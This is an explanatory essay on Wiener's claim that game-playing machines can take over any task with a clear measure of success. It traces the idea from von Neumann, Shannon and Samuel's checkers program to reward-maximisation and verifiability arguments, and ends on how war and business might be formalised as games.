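# Can game-playing machines automate any measurable task, and are war, business and diplomacy games?

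## Games, payoffs and machines that learn by playing

In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that a game-playing machine can take over any function whose performance has a clear, objective criterion of merit, and that people could formalise war and business as games with definite rules. These claims raise the questions of how far a machine can get with only a score to improve, and whether a war, a market or a negotiation has the parts of a game. Wiener was thinking mainly of a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had built at IBM, which he contrasted with the mathematical theory of games that John von Neumann had founded in the 1920s.

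### What counts as a game

In mathematics, a game has defined players, permitted moves and a rule that assigns each player a number, called the payoff, for every way the game can end. The payoff expresses how good that ending is for that player. Forgó (2004) points out in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory* that pure dice games fall outside the theory because their players make no decisions.

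In game theory, a strategy is a complete rule for choosing a move in every situation a player can face, which is much more than the word usually means. A strategy for White in chess would be a book with an entry for every position in which White might have to move, and two books that differ in a single entry are different strategies. Once both players have chosen their books, somebody else could move the pieces by looking up each move. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as two or more players, with a set of strategies and a payoff function for each. This definition doesn't require boards or cards, which is why the theory could spread from parlour games to social life in general. But anyone who wants to treat a war as a game in this sense has to specify the players, all their strategies and their payoff functions.

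In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The central result about such games is the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928. It states that every such game with finitely many strategies has a number called its value. The first player can secure at least this value on average, whatever the second does, and the second can stop the first from averaging more. The guarantees are averages because the players may have to choose their strategies at random.

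Forgó illustrates this with a penalty kick. The kicker and goalkeeper both commit before the ball moves. The numbers, which are invented but plausible, are goals in ten attempts.

| | Keeper goes right | Keeper stays in the middle | Keeper goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick to the right | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Kick to the middle | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Kick to the left | 9 | 8 | 5 |

A kicker who always shoots to the same side can count on only 5 goals in ten, since the keeper will soon be waiting there. A keeper who always stays in the middle will concede no more than 8. No fixed choice by either player closes this gap, but the two can close it by varying their choices at random. If the kicker shoots right and left with a probability of about 0.416 each and to the middle with 0.168, the average is about 7.17 goals in ten wherever the keeper goes. A keeper who moves in the same proportions concedes no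 more than that average, wherever the kicker shoots.

The guarantee is cautious. Against a keeper who always dives right, the kicker does better to abandon the mix and shoot left every time, scoring 9 goals. Wiener (1960) emphasized this point in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, using the example of Admiral Nelson, who judged how inexperienced the continental navies were and took risks that would have been foolish against a perfect enemy. Wiener argued that a realistic theory of games had to account for what a player learns from an opponent's record.

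Most dealings between people are also not zero-sum. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The background paper to the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics credits Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with turning attention from games like chess to this mixture, which Schelling found in almost every decision that involves several people. The tool for analysing such games came from John Nash, a doctoral student at Princeton, who published a one-page paper in 1950 defining what is now called a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only his own (Giocoli, 2017). Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one such equilibrium, provided that players may choose among their strategies at random.

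An equilibrium in a mixed-motive game offers weaker guarantees than the value of a zero-sum game. Suppose two firms each choose a low or a high output. If both choose low, the price stays up and each earns 3. If both choose high, each earns 2. If only one chooses high, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Both choosing high is an equilibrium, because a firm that switches to low alone drops from 2 to 1. Both choosing low is not, because either firm can raise its earnings from 3 to 4 by switching to high. An equilibrium can therefore leave both players worse off than another outcome would. Other games have several equilibria, and even a player who knows all the theory must guess which one the others expect.

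### Chess without perfect play

Chess is a much simpler case for the theory. It is zero-sum, it involves no chance once the players have drawn colours, and both players see everything. The theory implies that every position in a game like this is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a position in which each side can force at least a draw. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, imagined a match between two perfect players. They draw colours and survey the pieces for a moment, and then either one of them resigns or they agree to a draw.

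Shannon, an engineer and mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, knew of no practical way to find out which it would be. In principle, one can follow every possible line of play to its end and then work backwards. He assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so that a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 10³ possibilities. Games of about 40 moves a side then have 10¹²⁰ variations. He wrote that a machine examining one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though the division gives a figure closer to 10¹⁰⁶. Storing the right move for each position in advance wouldn't help either, because there are about 10⁴³ positions.

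Some games have a shortcut. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the player about to move loses. A machine that applies this test plays Nim perfectly, and Westinghouse built and exhibited one.

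Shannon doubted that chess would ever have an exact test of that kind. He proposed an approximate one, an evaluation function, which is a formula that scores an unfinished position by features such as material and mobility:

f(P) = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5(d + s + i) + 0.1m + …

Each small letter stands for White's number minus Black's. The letters k, q, r, b, n and p refer to kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns; d, s and i to doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are three kinds of weakness; and m to mobility, the number of legal moves. The king counts for 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else combined. Suppose White is a rook ahead, Black has two extra pawns, White has one more isolated pawn than Black, and White has six more legal moves. The score is 5 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 3.1 in White's favour. Chess players had long used these piece values, but Shannon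 described the 0.5 and the 0.1 as rough guesses.

A score like this can be misleading in the middle of an exchange. If White takes a queen, the score puts White nine points ahead, even if Black can take White's queen on the next move. Shannon therefore combined the formula with a limited look-ahead. In his worked example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine positions to score. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest of its three scores. Those minimums are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move, which has the highest minimum. The same alternation of lowest and highest extends to any depth. It follows the reasoning of the minimax theorem, but uses estimates at the ends of the tree instead of true payoffs.

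Even looking three moves ahead for each side takes about 10⁹ evaluations, or more than 16 minutes at one per microsecond, and Shannon expected the resulting program to play weakly. By contrast, he noted, a chess master whom the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked to think aloud considered 44 positions in all. Shannon proposed that the program follow checks and captures until the position settles down, and drop unpromising moves early. He also wrote that the machine "will not learn by mistakes", so its play would improve only when somebody rewrote the program. He had no practical fix for this, but thought a second program might adjust the weights based on the games played.

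### What a change of weights does

Wiener defines a system as something that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule. In his account, a system learns if its rule changes in a way that tends to improve its performance by some criterion of merit, which in a game is winning.

His machine gives each legal move a figure of merit, a weighted sum of features such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, and plays the move with the highest figure. He supposes the weights of these three features start at 9:4:4 and might have been 10:3:2. Two invented moves show how this difference can change the machine's choice. Move A scores 2 for command, 1 for mobility and 1 for pieces; move B scores 1, 3 and 2. With the first set of weights, A is worth 18 + 4 + 4 = 26 and B is worth 9 + 12 + 8 = 29, so the machine plays B. With the second set, A is worth 20 + 3 + 2 = 25 and B is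 worth 10 + 9 + 4 = 23, so the machine plays A, although the board and the rules are the same.

The machine learns by reviewing finished games and finding which weights would have favoured the positions that occurred mostly in wins. A machine with fixed weights has what Wiener calls a rigid chess personality, and a trick that has beaten it once will always beat it. If the machine adjusts its weights, an opponent's old tricks begin to fail. The programmer has supplied the method of adjustment but has not foreseen the habits it produces. Wiener thought the history of Samuel's machine proved this, because a programmer who had foreseen them all would have had no trouble beating it.

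### How Samuel's program worked

Arthur Samuel described the program in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). He chose checkers over chess because its simpler rules let him focus more on learning, though a full search was still infeasible, with some 10⁴⁰ choices of moves to explore. He listed the conditions an activity must meet for such a study, including a definite goal and definite, known rules. He noted that games meet the second condition but many economically important problems do not. A machine might in principle learn the rules too, but he preferred to leave that until later.

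The playing part of the program follows Shannon. It ran on an IBM 704 computer and took about 30 seconds per move. The program looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and went further when a capture or an exchange was pending, up to a limit of 20 moves. It scored the positions at the ends of these lines with a weighted sum of features, then carried the scores back through the tree, assuming each side would choose its best move. The resulting score for the current position is called the backed-up score.

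Samuel tried two kinds of learning on top of this. The simpler was rote learning, in which the program stored the positions it met in play, each with its backed-up score. If a search three moves deep ended at a stored position whose score also came from a three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It then stored the new result, which later games could build on. At first the program played aimlessly in endings such as two kings against one, where almost every line eventually leads to a win, because it scored quick and slow wins alike. Samuel fixed this by reducing the score slightly with each step back through the tree, so that nearer wins ranked higher. To save space, the program also deleted positions it seldom used. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but it remained poor in the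 middle game. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that a real improvement in the middle game would take at least twenty times as many positions.

The second kind, which he called learning by generalization, changed the weights. The program used 16 of its 38 features at a time and kept the rest in reserve. At each turn it compared the score it had given the position at its previous turn with the backed-up score of the current position, which came from looking further ahead in the same game. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta meant that the earlier score had been too low and that the features favoring the program should get more weight, while a negative delta meant they should get less. The program kept a running record of how well each feature's sign agreed with the sign of delta, and set the weights from that record. A feature that repeatedly ranked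 last moved to the end of the reserve list, and the first feature on the list replaced it.

Samuel saw that this method is circular, because the formula is corrected only against itself. Two things limited the problem. The deeper the search goes, the less the formula's quality matters, so the later number is usually the better one. Samuel also excluded one feature, the advantage in pieces, from the learning and fixed its direction by hand. Without this fixed term, the program could have settled on features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board, and its predictions would always have come true without having anything to do with good play. If the term's direction had been reversed, the program would have learned to lose its pieces more and more skilfully. Samuel described the term as, in effect, one of the instructions that define the machine's task, so even in this early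 case the machine did not find out for itself what counted as doing well.

The program trained by playing against itself, a method now known as self-play. Samuel divided it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. When Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three of these the program usually set Alpha's heaviest weight to zero to get it out of a dead end. Wiener's sketch, in which the outcomes of whole games decide the weights, is therefore a simplification. Outcomes determined whether Beta copied Alpha and when Alpha's heaviest weight was reset. Alpha made finer adjustments during play, about 20 times in an average game of 68 moves, so the program learned far more from a single game than it could have from one win or loss.

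In a first series of 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Amateurs who played the program partway through found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end observers were calling it a better-than-average player, but its weights swung widely. Samuel then made it slower to admit new features and less responsive to a positive delta, which might only reflect a blunder by the opponent. He also required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warned that the two results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had switched off the copying for some of the second series. The weights had still become much steadier. After 13 or 14 games the program had corrected many features that had started out with the wrong sign.

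### The program against strong players

Samuel's main result was that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. It needed the rules, a sense of direction, and a redundant, incomplete list of features whose weights and signs were unknown. Samuel's own play was a modest standard, since according to Wiener he was no expert at checkers and could beat the program again after a little instruction and practice.

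In 1962 Samuel's checkers program beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom IBM advertised as one of the country's best. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an analysis of the game by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who checked it with Chinook, his own much stronger checkers program. The game was level until Nealey's sixteenth move, which gave away a king for nothing. Samuel's program later made a serious mistake, on a move that Samuel had annotated as a master stroke, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. In a rematch by post in 1963, Nealey won one game and drew the other five. He did not become state champion until 1966.

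Samuel's program faced stronger opponents in 1966, when IBM sponsored the world championship match between Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury on condition that both men play the program. Each played four games against it, and by Schaeffer's account it lost all eight rather easily. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) dates the match to 1965 and reports a slightly better result against Hellman, with four losses by mail and a draw in one hurried game across the board. Samuel still conceded that the program could not outplay the best human players. Wiener had been too hopeful in 1964 when he wrote that, with a little more work on the endgame, it might begin to approach master level.

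The search had improved most by 1967. Samuel now used alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. Shannon's example with the three moves shows the principle. Once the program has valued White's first move at +1, it can reject the second as soon as it finds a reply that lowers its value to −7, without examining Black's other replies. Samuel calculated that with eight moves to consider at each point and an ideal order of search, a program could look ten moves ahead in about five minutes, while a full search to that depth would take more than 1,000 hours. The program still chooses the same move as it would after a full search.

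The program could weigh the features on its list but could not invent new ones, and more searching did not remove that limit. Samuel reported no progress on the problem in eight years. The features still came from Samuel, who was a mediocre checkers player, and from masters who could not put what they knew into words he could use.

After the win over Nealey, magazines and scientists repeated for decades that computers had become unbeatable at checkers, and most researchers moved on to chess. In 1992, Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's research council why it had turned down his request for money to work on checkers. The official asked whether Samuel hadn't already solved the game thirty years earlier. It was still unsolved. Schaeffer and his colleagues finished solving it in 2007, according to the later edition of his book *One Jump Ahead*.

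## The case that a clear measure of success is enough

Samuel's program never reached master level, but it outplayed Samuel himself. Wiener concluded from this, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, that a game-playing machine can take over any function that is "subject to a clear-cut, objective criterion of merit". His criterion of merit is a measure of success, meaning any rule or procedure for judging how well a task has gone. He was certain that the technique would spread to many fields where nobody had tried it.

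### From checkers to any function

The argument rests on the fact that a player can know for certain who won a game without having any idea how to win. An intelligent child who reads the rules of checkers in front of a board will have no doubts about them by the end. But Samuel could not get the masters to put the principles of good play into words he could use. The makers of a learning machine therefore have to give it a way to tell who won, but they don't have to explain how to play well.

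If this is right, people can automate work that they cannot explain. Without methods of learning, programmers had to spell out the solution to every problem in exact detail, which was slow and expensive. Samuel hoped that programs that learned from experience would eventually remove the need for much of this programming. He thought that a very large amount of the work people did in 1959 made trivial demands on the intellect but still involved some learning.

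Wiener conceded that a checkers machine almost certainly chooses from a narrower range of policies than a person does. But a person's intelligence and imagination also limit their range, and he saw no essential difference between these limits and the machine's. In *Science* in 1960, he had already rejected the popular view that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it.

Wiener extended the argument from checkers in stages. His chess-playing friends expected machines of master class within ten to twenty-five years, and after chess there would be Go. War and business came next, and Wiener suspected that planners were already turning nuclear war into a game with definite rules. Finally, he extended the claim to any function with a clear measure of success. Unlike the move from checkers to chess, which adds complexity, this last step removes the opponent, the board and the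 turns, and Wiener gave no separate argument for it. His working example was still Samuel's checkers program, which had fixed rules, an exact result and as much practice as computer time allowed.

Wiener did name a case in which the method fails. In the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves, the mallets are flamingoes, the arches are soldiers who march about the field, and the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules and sending players to the headsman. Wiener wrote that winning has no meaning there, so nobody can learn a successful policy. The moving balls and arches make the game difficult, but a player who earned a point for every ball through an arch could still get better at it. The Queen's rule changes prevent this, because a shot that earns a point now may be punished a minute later, so past results are no guide to the next shot.

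Wiener claimed that if a function has a clear, objective measure of success, a machine can learn to perform it. He also claimed that no machine can learn a function without such a measure. He did not specify how long the learning would take, what it would cost, how many attempts the machine would need or how good it would become.

These omissions matter because a measure of success can be clear and still give a machine nothing to learn from. A safe with a ten-digit code, for example, either opens or stays shut. A wrong code gives no hint about the right one, so a machine can only try the 10 billion codes one by one, which could take 317 years at one per second. Samuel's program, by contrast, could correct its weights long before either side had won.

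Wiener knew that a machine might not get enough trials to learn from. In the *Science* article he ruled out training one on real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be gone before there had been enough of them, and concluded that it would have to learn from some kind of war game. He also granted, at the end of his chapter on game-playing machines, that finding a sharp test of good performance raises many problems.

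### Playing the opponent instead of the perfect game

Wiener accepted that war and business competition have no complete theory, but this did not count against his claim, because chess and checkers have none either. Working out every line of play to the end allows people to play tic-tac-toe perfectly but is impossible in checkers, and Wiener saw no reason to think it the best policy against an opponent with limitations of his own.

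Wiener argued that if Admiral Nelson had assumed a perfect enemy, he would have ended up in a long, indecisive struggle that he might have lost. His other example was Napoleon, who took account of the Austrian commander Wurmser's rigidity when fighting him in Italy. On this view, a good commander estimates the enemy's skill and judgement as well as their ships and men.

Wiener wanted a more realistic theory of games that would cover at least two activities. During a game, the player follows a settled policy. Between games, he studies past games, including those of his opponent and of people he has never met, to see which policies have worked. Wiener added a third level, judging how much of the past is still relevant. As chess theory develops, older games become less instructive, though a shrewd theorist may notice that a fashionable line has lost its value and return to an earlier one before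 his opponents do. Each level requires a longer stretch of the past than the one below it. Wiener thought that searching for a policy that is best on every level at once could only end in confusion.

Samuel's program worked on the lower levels, since it used weights to choose moves and changed those weights with experience. Wiener saw no definite limit to how many levels machines might reach, although he expected the brain to stay ahead on some level for a long time.

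Exploiting an opponent's habits carries a risk that Wiener's two examples leave out. Suppose a penalty kicker always shoots left because the keeper always dives right. Once the keeper notices, the kicker will do worse than with the random mixture. Nelson and Napoleon did well because their enemies did not adapt in time. The cautious guarantee becomes more valuable against an enemy who is also learning.

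Wiener's claim still covers much more than it would if machines needed the full list of strategies and payoffs that von Neumann's theory requires. A learning machine of Wiener's type instead needs a set of permitted moves, some experience to learn from and a verdict on how things turned out. If Wiener is right, lacking a complete theory of war is no more of an obstacle to automating it than lacking a complete theory of checkers was to Samuel.

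### Shannon's list and Samuel's conditions

Fourteen years before Wiener's book, Shannon had hoped that a chess program would help people solve more important problems. He listed eight kinds of machine that might follow: machines to design filters and equalizers, design relay and switching circuits, route telephone calls according to the circumstances of each call, do symbolic mathematics, translate languages, make strategic decisions in simplified military operations, orchestrate a melody, and carry out logical deductions. He believed all of them were possible in the immediate future and several deserved serious consideration on economic grounds.

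Shannon described machines for these tasks that would work on things other than numbers and proceed by general principles and trial and error, with something like judgement. Their answers would range in quality from best to worst instead of being simply right or wrong. For example, a machine that designed good filters would be useful even if its filters were not always the best possible. He did not propose that a clear measure of success was what the tasks had in common.

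Some of Shannon's tasks have an obvious measure. An engineer can calculate how closely a filter meets its specification and count the relays in a circuit. Shannon named no measure for translating a text or orchestrating a melody, and any measure would seem to depend on asking people what they think of the result. Whether such tasks satisfy Wiener's condition depends on whether a human verdict can count as objective. Shannon included military decisions only in simplified form, and he chose chess as the starting point because both its moves and its goal were sharply defined.

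Samuel was more exacting. His full list of conditions for an activity suitable for studying machine learning has five items:

1. Nobody knows a procedure that guarantees a win or a draw.
2. The activity has a definite goal, and at least one intermediate goal that the programmer knows to help or hinder it.
3. Its rules are definite and known.
4. People already know enough about the activity to test the program's progress.
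5. Many people are familiar with it, so that they can understand what the program is doing.

Samuel added that a program that can play against human opponents "adds spice to the study". He was choosing an experiment, so not all of his conditions matter to Wiener's claim. A machine might well learn an activity that few people know, even if its inventor would have trouble showing that it had. Known rules and an intermediate goal are more important. Samuel's program needed the rules to look ahead, and it needed the count of pieces to judge its progress long before a game ended. Wiener's condition does not include an intermediate goal. He also included business, which is hard to reconcile with Samuel's remark, five years earlier, that the rules of many economically important problems are not known.

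Samuel also described two ways of building a learning machine. One was to train a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which he expected to lead to a general-purpose learner. He thought practical devices of this type were a long way off, because animals have far larger networks of nerve cells than anyone could then build or simulate. The other was to design a highly organised program that could learn only specific things. He chose this because it was much more efficient and already feasible, though it required new programming for every application.

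Wiener's main evidence thus came from a specialised machine, for which Samuel had supplied a list of features of checkers positions. Samuel had also tried several abstract ways of scoring positions without the usual concepts of checkers, and none worked. His results support the idea that engineers can build a learning machine for one function after another, with new human work each time, but they are much weaker evidence for a single method that needs only a measure of success.

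### One reward for many abilities

Four researchers at the AI company DeepMind later proposed in *Reward is enough* that a single method, reinforcement learning, might be enough (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). Reinforcement learning trains a learner by making actions followed by high scores more likely. At each time step, the learner, called an agent, receives an observation and chooses an action based on everything it has observed and done so far. The environment responds with the next observation. Each observation includes a reward, a single number that measures progress towards a goal. The agent tries to maximise some total of these rewards, which may be a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less, or an average per step.

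The way rewards are added up can change what an agent should do. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it can either pick up one pebble a day for ten days, or spend nine days building a scoop and collect 12 pebbles on the tenth. The scoop has the higher simple total, 12 against 10. But if each day's delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth, picking up pebbles by hand is worth about 6.5 and the scoop only about 4.6. A measure of success therefore needs a rule for adding up results over time as well as a way of scoring them.

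Silver and colleagues hypothesise that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". In their view, an agent acquires perception, language, planning or social skill because it needs them to earn its reward. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, handle them, remember where they are and perhaps persuade young children to make less mess. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might learn to recognise them, then study the tides that move them, and eventually found a corporation to collect them.

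People can induce almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for example by giving a reward for each object that a program identifies correctly. Silver and colleagues call their own hypothesis much stronger, because they propose that the abilities will appear without anyone rewarding them separately. Their main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Earlier Go researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, yet it discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead.

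This position is stronger than Wiener's in one respect, because it holds that one reward can produce many abilities, whereas Wiener required a measure of success for each function that a machine was to take over. It is also looser about what counts as a measure. Silver and colleagues allow the reward to come from people, through a thumbs-up, a questionnaire or a spoken comment, and they mention goals as vague as "I'll know it when I see it". Even the kitchen robot's reward for cleanliness could come from occasional human inspection. Rewards of this kind would cover Shannon's translations and melodies, but they would not meet Wiener's requirement that the measure be "objective".

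"Reward is enough" argues that the environment must be rich enough to demand the abilities the agent is meant to develop, and that an agent cannot learn over long or endless stretches of experience without intermediate feedback. The paper gives no guarantee about how much experience an agent needs, and it acknowledges that one can construct environments in which learning fails. It conjectures that powerful learning agents would become generally intelligent in practice, and supports this with results from board games, video games and robotic gripping, which it describes as far narrower than the natural world.

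Silver and colleagues also revive Wiener's argument against perfect play. An agent that maximises its own reward treats other agents as part of its environment, and it can do better than an equilibrium strategy by exploiting their mistakes. If the others adapt to it, however, it may have to randomise its actions to avoid being exploited, as the penalty kicker does. Silver and colleagues add that the highest total reward an agent can obtain in a given environment has a single value, while a mixed-motive game can have several equilibria with different payoffs.

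The most direct criticism is of using a single number as the reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply, argues that intelligence involves weighing several conflicting objectives, and that an agent will not necessarily learn to do this by maximising one number. The alternative is a reward with a separate component for each objective. The reply also argues that a powerful agent with a single reward is undesirable even if the method works, because it makes harmful outcomes much more likely.

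Silver and colleagues pointed out that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but a weighted sum cannot always select a balanced option. Suppose one delivery plan scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a third scores 4 for each. If the two weights add up to 1, one of the extreme plans always scores at least 5 while the balanced plan scores 4, so no choice of weights selects the balanced plan. A manager who wants balance would need another formula, such as the lower of the two scores. That is still a single number, so the example does not refute the hypothesis, but somebody has to choose the right trade-off before training starts.

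Richard Sutton, one of the four DeepMind researchers, had suggested in 2004 that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. If he is right, any goal could in principle meet Wiener's condition, though finding the right reward might still be hard. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the requirements that goals must meet for Sutton's idea to hold.

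Two of the four have since restated their position. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will acquire superhuman capabilities mainly by learning from experience, whereas language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Silver has also started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia, that the company wants to build a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, without initial training on human data.

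### Tasks that are easy to check

Developers of language models have combined the two sources of learning. A model first learns from human text and then practises on tasks with a verifiable reward, a training score produced by an automatic check such as a unit test for code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), wrote that this practice became a major new stage of training in 2025. By working on mathematics and programming puzzles, the models learned to break problems into intermediate steps, which looks like reasoning to people.

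The same development led the AI researcher Jason Wei to restate Wiener's claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku puzzle, for example, takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. A new diet is harder to check than to propose. Anyone can suggest eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether this is good for people would take years.

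According to Wei's verifier's law, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the result is to verify, and AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes no more than a few seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's real quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse.

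Wiener's phrase "clear-cut, objective" roughly covers two properties on Wei's list, that people agree on what is good and that the check closely matches quality. The other properties concern how much a machine can practice and how much it learns from each attempt, which Wiener left open. Researchers could agree in advance to judge the diet by counting heart attacks in a large trial, which would meet Wiener's condition. But the diet would still be a poor candidate for training by Wei's list, because each attempt takes years.

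The safe with the ten-digit code is a harder case. Checking a code is objective and quick, but it doesn't rank the wrong ones. Wei argues that a score of right or wrong is good enough when averaged over many examples. This helps only if the machine sometimes succeeds, since the average of any number of failures is zero. Wei makes a similar point in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* about language models, which first imitate successful human solutions until they get some problems right, and only then learn from their own attempts.

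As evidence for the law, Wei observes that most of the benchmarks proposed for AI are easy to verify, and that AI systems have so far solved them. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. His other example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes candidate solutions, scores them automatically and keeps improving them. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Only a single good answer was needed, so the system did not have to do well on any other problem.

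Wei makes a stronger claim than Wiener. Wiener wrote that a machine may take over a function with a clear measure, while Wei writes that AI will solve the task, and he believes that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved within the next few years. A later version, which Wei calls the verifier's rule, makes no claim about how long a solution will take, though it repeats his personal forecast. The words "possible to solve" also make the rule harder to disprove, because a defender could always say that an unsolved problem has no solution. The forecast is easier to test because it has a rough deadline.

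The later version also extends the rule beyond computing. Wei expects AI eventually to find the best catalyst for a chemical reaction, or the car shape that covers a quarter of a mile fastest, provided that people build systems to measure the results quickly and at scale. In his account, preparatory work can make a task easier to verify. An answer key makes a mathematics competition easy to mark, and a good set of tests spares programmers from reading every line of code. Wei thus treats verifiability as a matter of degree, whereas Wiener wrote as if a function either has a criterion or lacks one.

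In November 2025, Karpathy's *Verifiability* put the same idea in terms of jobs. He wrote that someone forecasting the effects of computers in the 1980s should have asked which tasks people could specify as a fixed procedure, such as typing and bookkeeping. For AI, he argued, the better question is which tasks a machine can practise. To practise a task, the machine must be able to start again from the beginning, make a great many attempts, and have each one rewarded automatically. Chess and much of programming meet all three conditions, but a real war meets none.

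Karpathy claims less than Wei, because he predicts which tasks will improve fastest but does not promise that AI will solve them all. He also rejects the reverse half of Wiener's claim, since he thinks a model may still improve where no check exists, either by imitating people or because skills carry over from other tasks, though he regards both routes as weaker. He lists creative and strategic work among the tasks that lag behind, along with anything that combines knowledge of the world with context and common sense. War and business, which Wiener suggested as the next candidates after board games, depend heavily on such work.

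Karpathy has since added another factor. MarketNews' *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026) reprints his account of an April 2026 talk, which he had a language model write and then read through himself. According to this reprint, a model's strengths depend on how much attention a task receives in training as well as on whether anyone can verify the result. Models may therefore improve at very different rates on two tasks that are equally easy to check, depending on what developers choose to train for.

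## The case that war, business and diplomacy can be written as games

When Wiener suggested in 1964 that people could turn war and business into games with definite rules, game theorists had been trying to do so for twenty years. They wanted to describe strategic activity exactly, whether or not a machine took part. If their description is right, it also supplies the measure of success that Wiener's machine needs, namely the payoff.

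### What the description must contain

O. G. Haywood, an American colonel, explained to officers how a battle fits the definition of a game. He was writing in the quarterly review of the Air University (1950), the US Air Force's centre for military education. The rules of a game have to specify the players, the moves, the payoffs and what each player may know at every point. In a military game, he wrote, the payoff is the "military worth" of the outcome. Each side controls some moves, such as where to deploy its troops, and chance determines others, such as a sudden change in the weather. A player can be more than one person. Two bridge partners count as a single player because the rules give them the same result, and Haywood treated a military force the same way.

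*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) treats strategies as "abstract objects without special qualities", and all that matters about the players is how much they like or dislike each result. The same table can therefore describe a naval battle and a price war. But anything that affects the result has to be entered in the table as a strategy, a chance event or a payoff, or it is left out of the analysis.

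In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern built a theory of economic and social organisation on games of strategy. The argument starts from the fact that people's decisions depend on one another. A wheat farmer can take the market price as given and work out how much to sow. But if a town has two petrol stations, each owner's best price depends on what the other charges. The economist Carl Kaysen, whom Schelling quotes in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), considered it the essence of a game that no player can take the others' actions as given. By this standard, bargaining, cartels and competition among a few large firms are all games.

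### Payoffs from preferences

A petrol station's payoff can be its profit, but a government at war has no such figure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived payoffs from choices between lotteries, a method Nash (1950) summarises in *The Bargaining Problem*. In his example, Mr. Smith may get a Buick, a Cadillac or some chance of either. Suppose Smith prefers the Cadillac to the Buick and the Buick to no car. The Cadillac then gets a payoff of 1 and no car a payoff of 0. The Buick's payoff comes from Smith's choice between a certain Buick and a lottery that gives him a Cadillac with probability p and otherwise nothing. If he finds the two equally good when p is, say, 0.7, the Buick's payoff is 0.7. He should then prefer the Buick to a coin toss between a Cadillac and nothing, which has a payoff of 0.5.

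This works if Smith's preferences meet certain conditions. He must be able to compare any two prospects. If he prefers A to B and B to C, he must prefer A to C, and some lottery between A and C must seem to him exactly as good as B. If he likes two prizes equally, swapping one for the other in a lottery must not change how he ranks that lottery. For anyone who meets these conditions, each prize can be given a payoff so that a lottery is worth the average of its prizes' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

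The method partly answers the objection that nobody can measure honour or security, because it relies on a government's choices instead of a unit of honour. The government has to say whether it would prefer a certain truce to a gamble with a 60 percent chance of victory and a 40 percent chance of defeat, and to answer many such questions consistently. Such consistency is hard for a government. Schelling pointed out that a group's decisions can look irrational simply because the members have different values and no procedure that makes them act as one.

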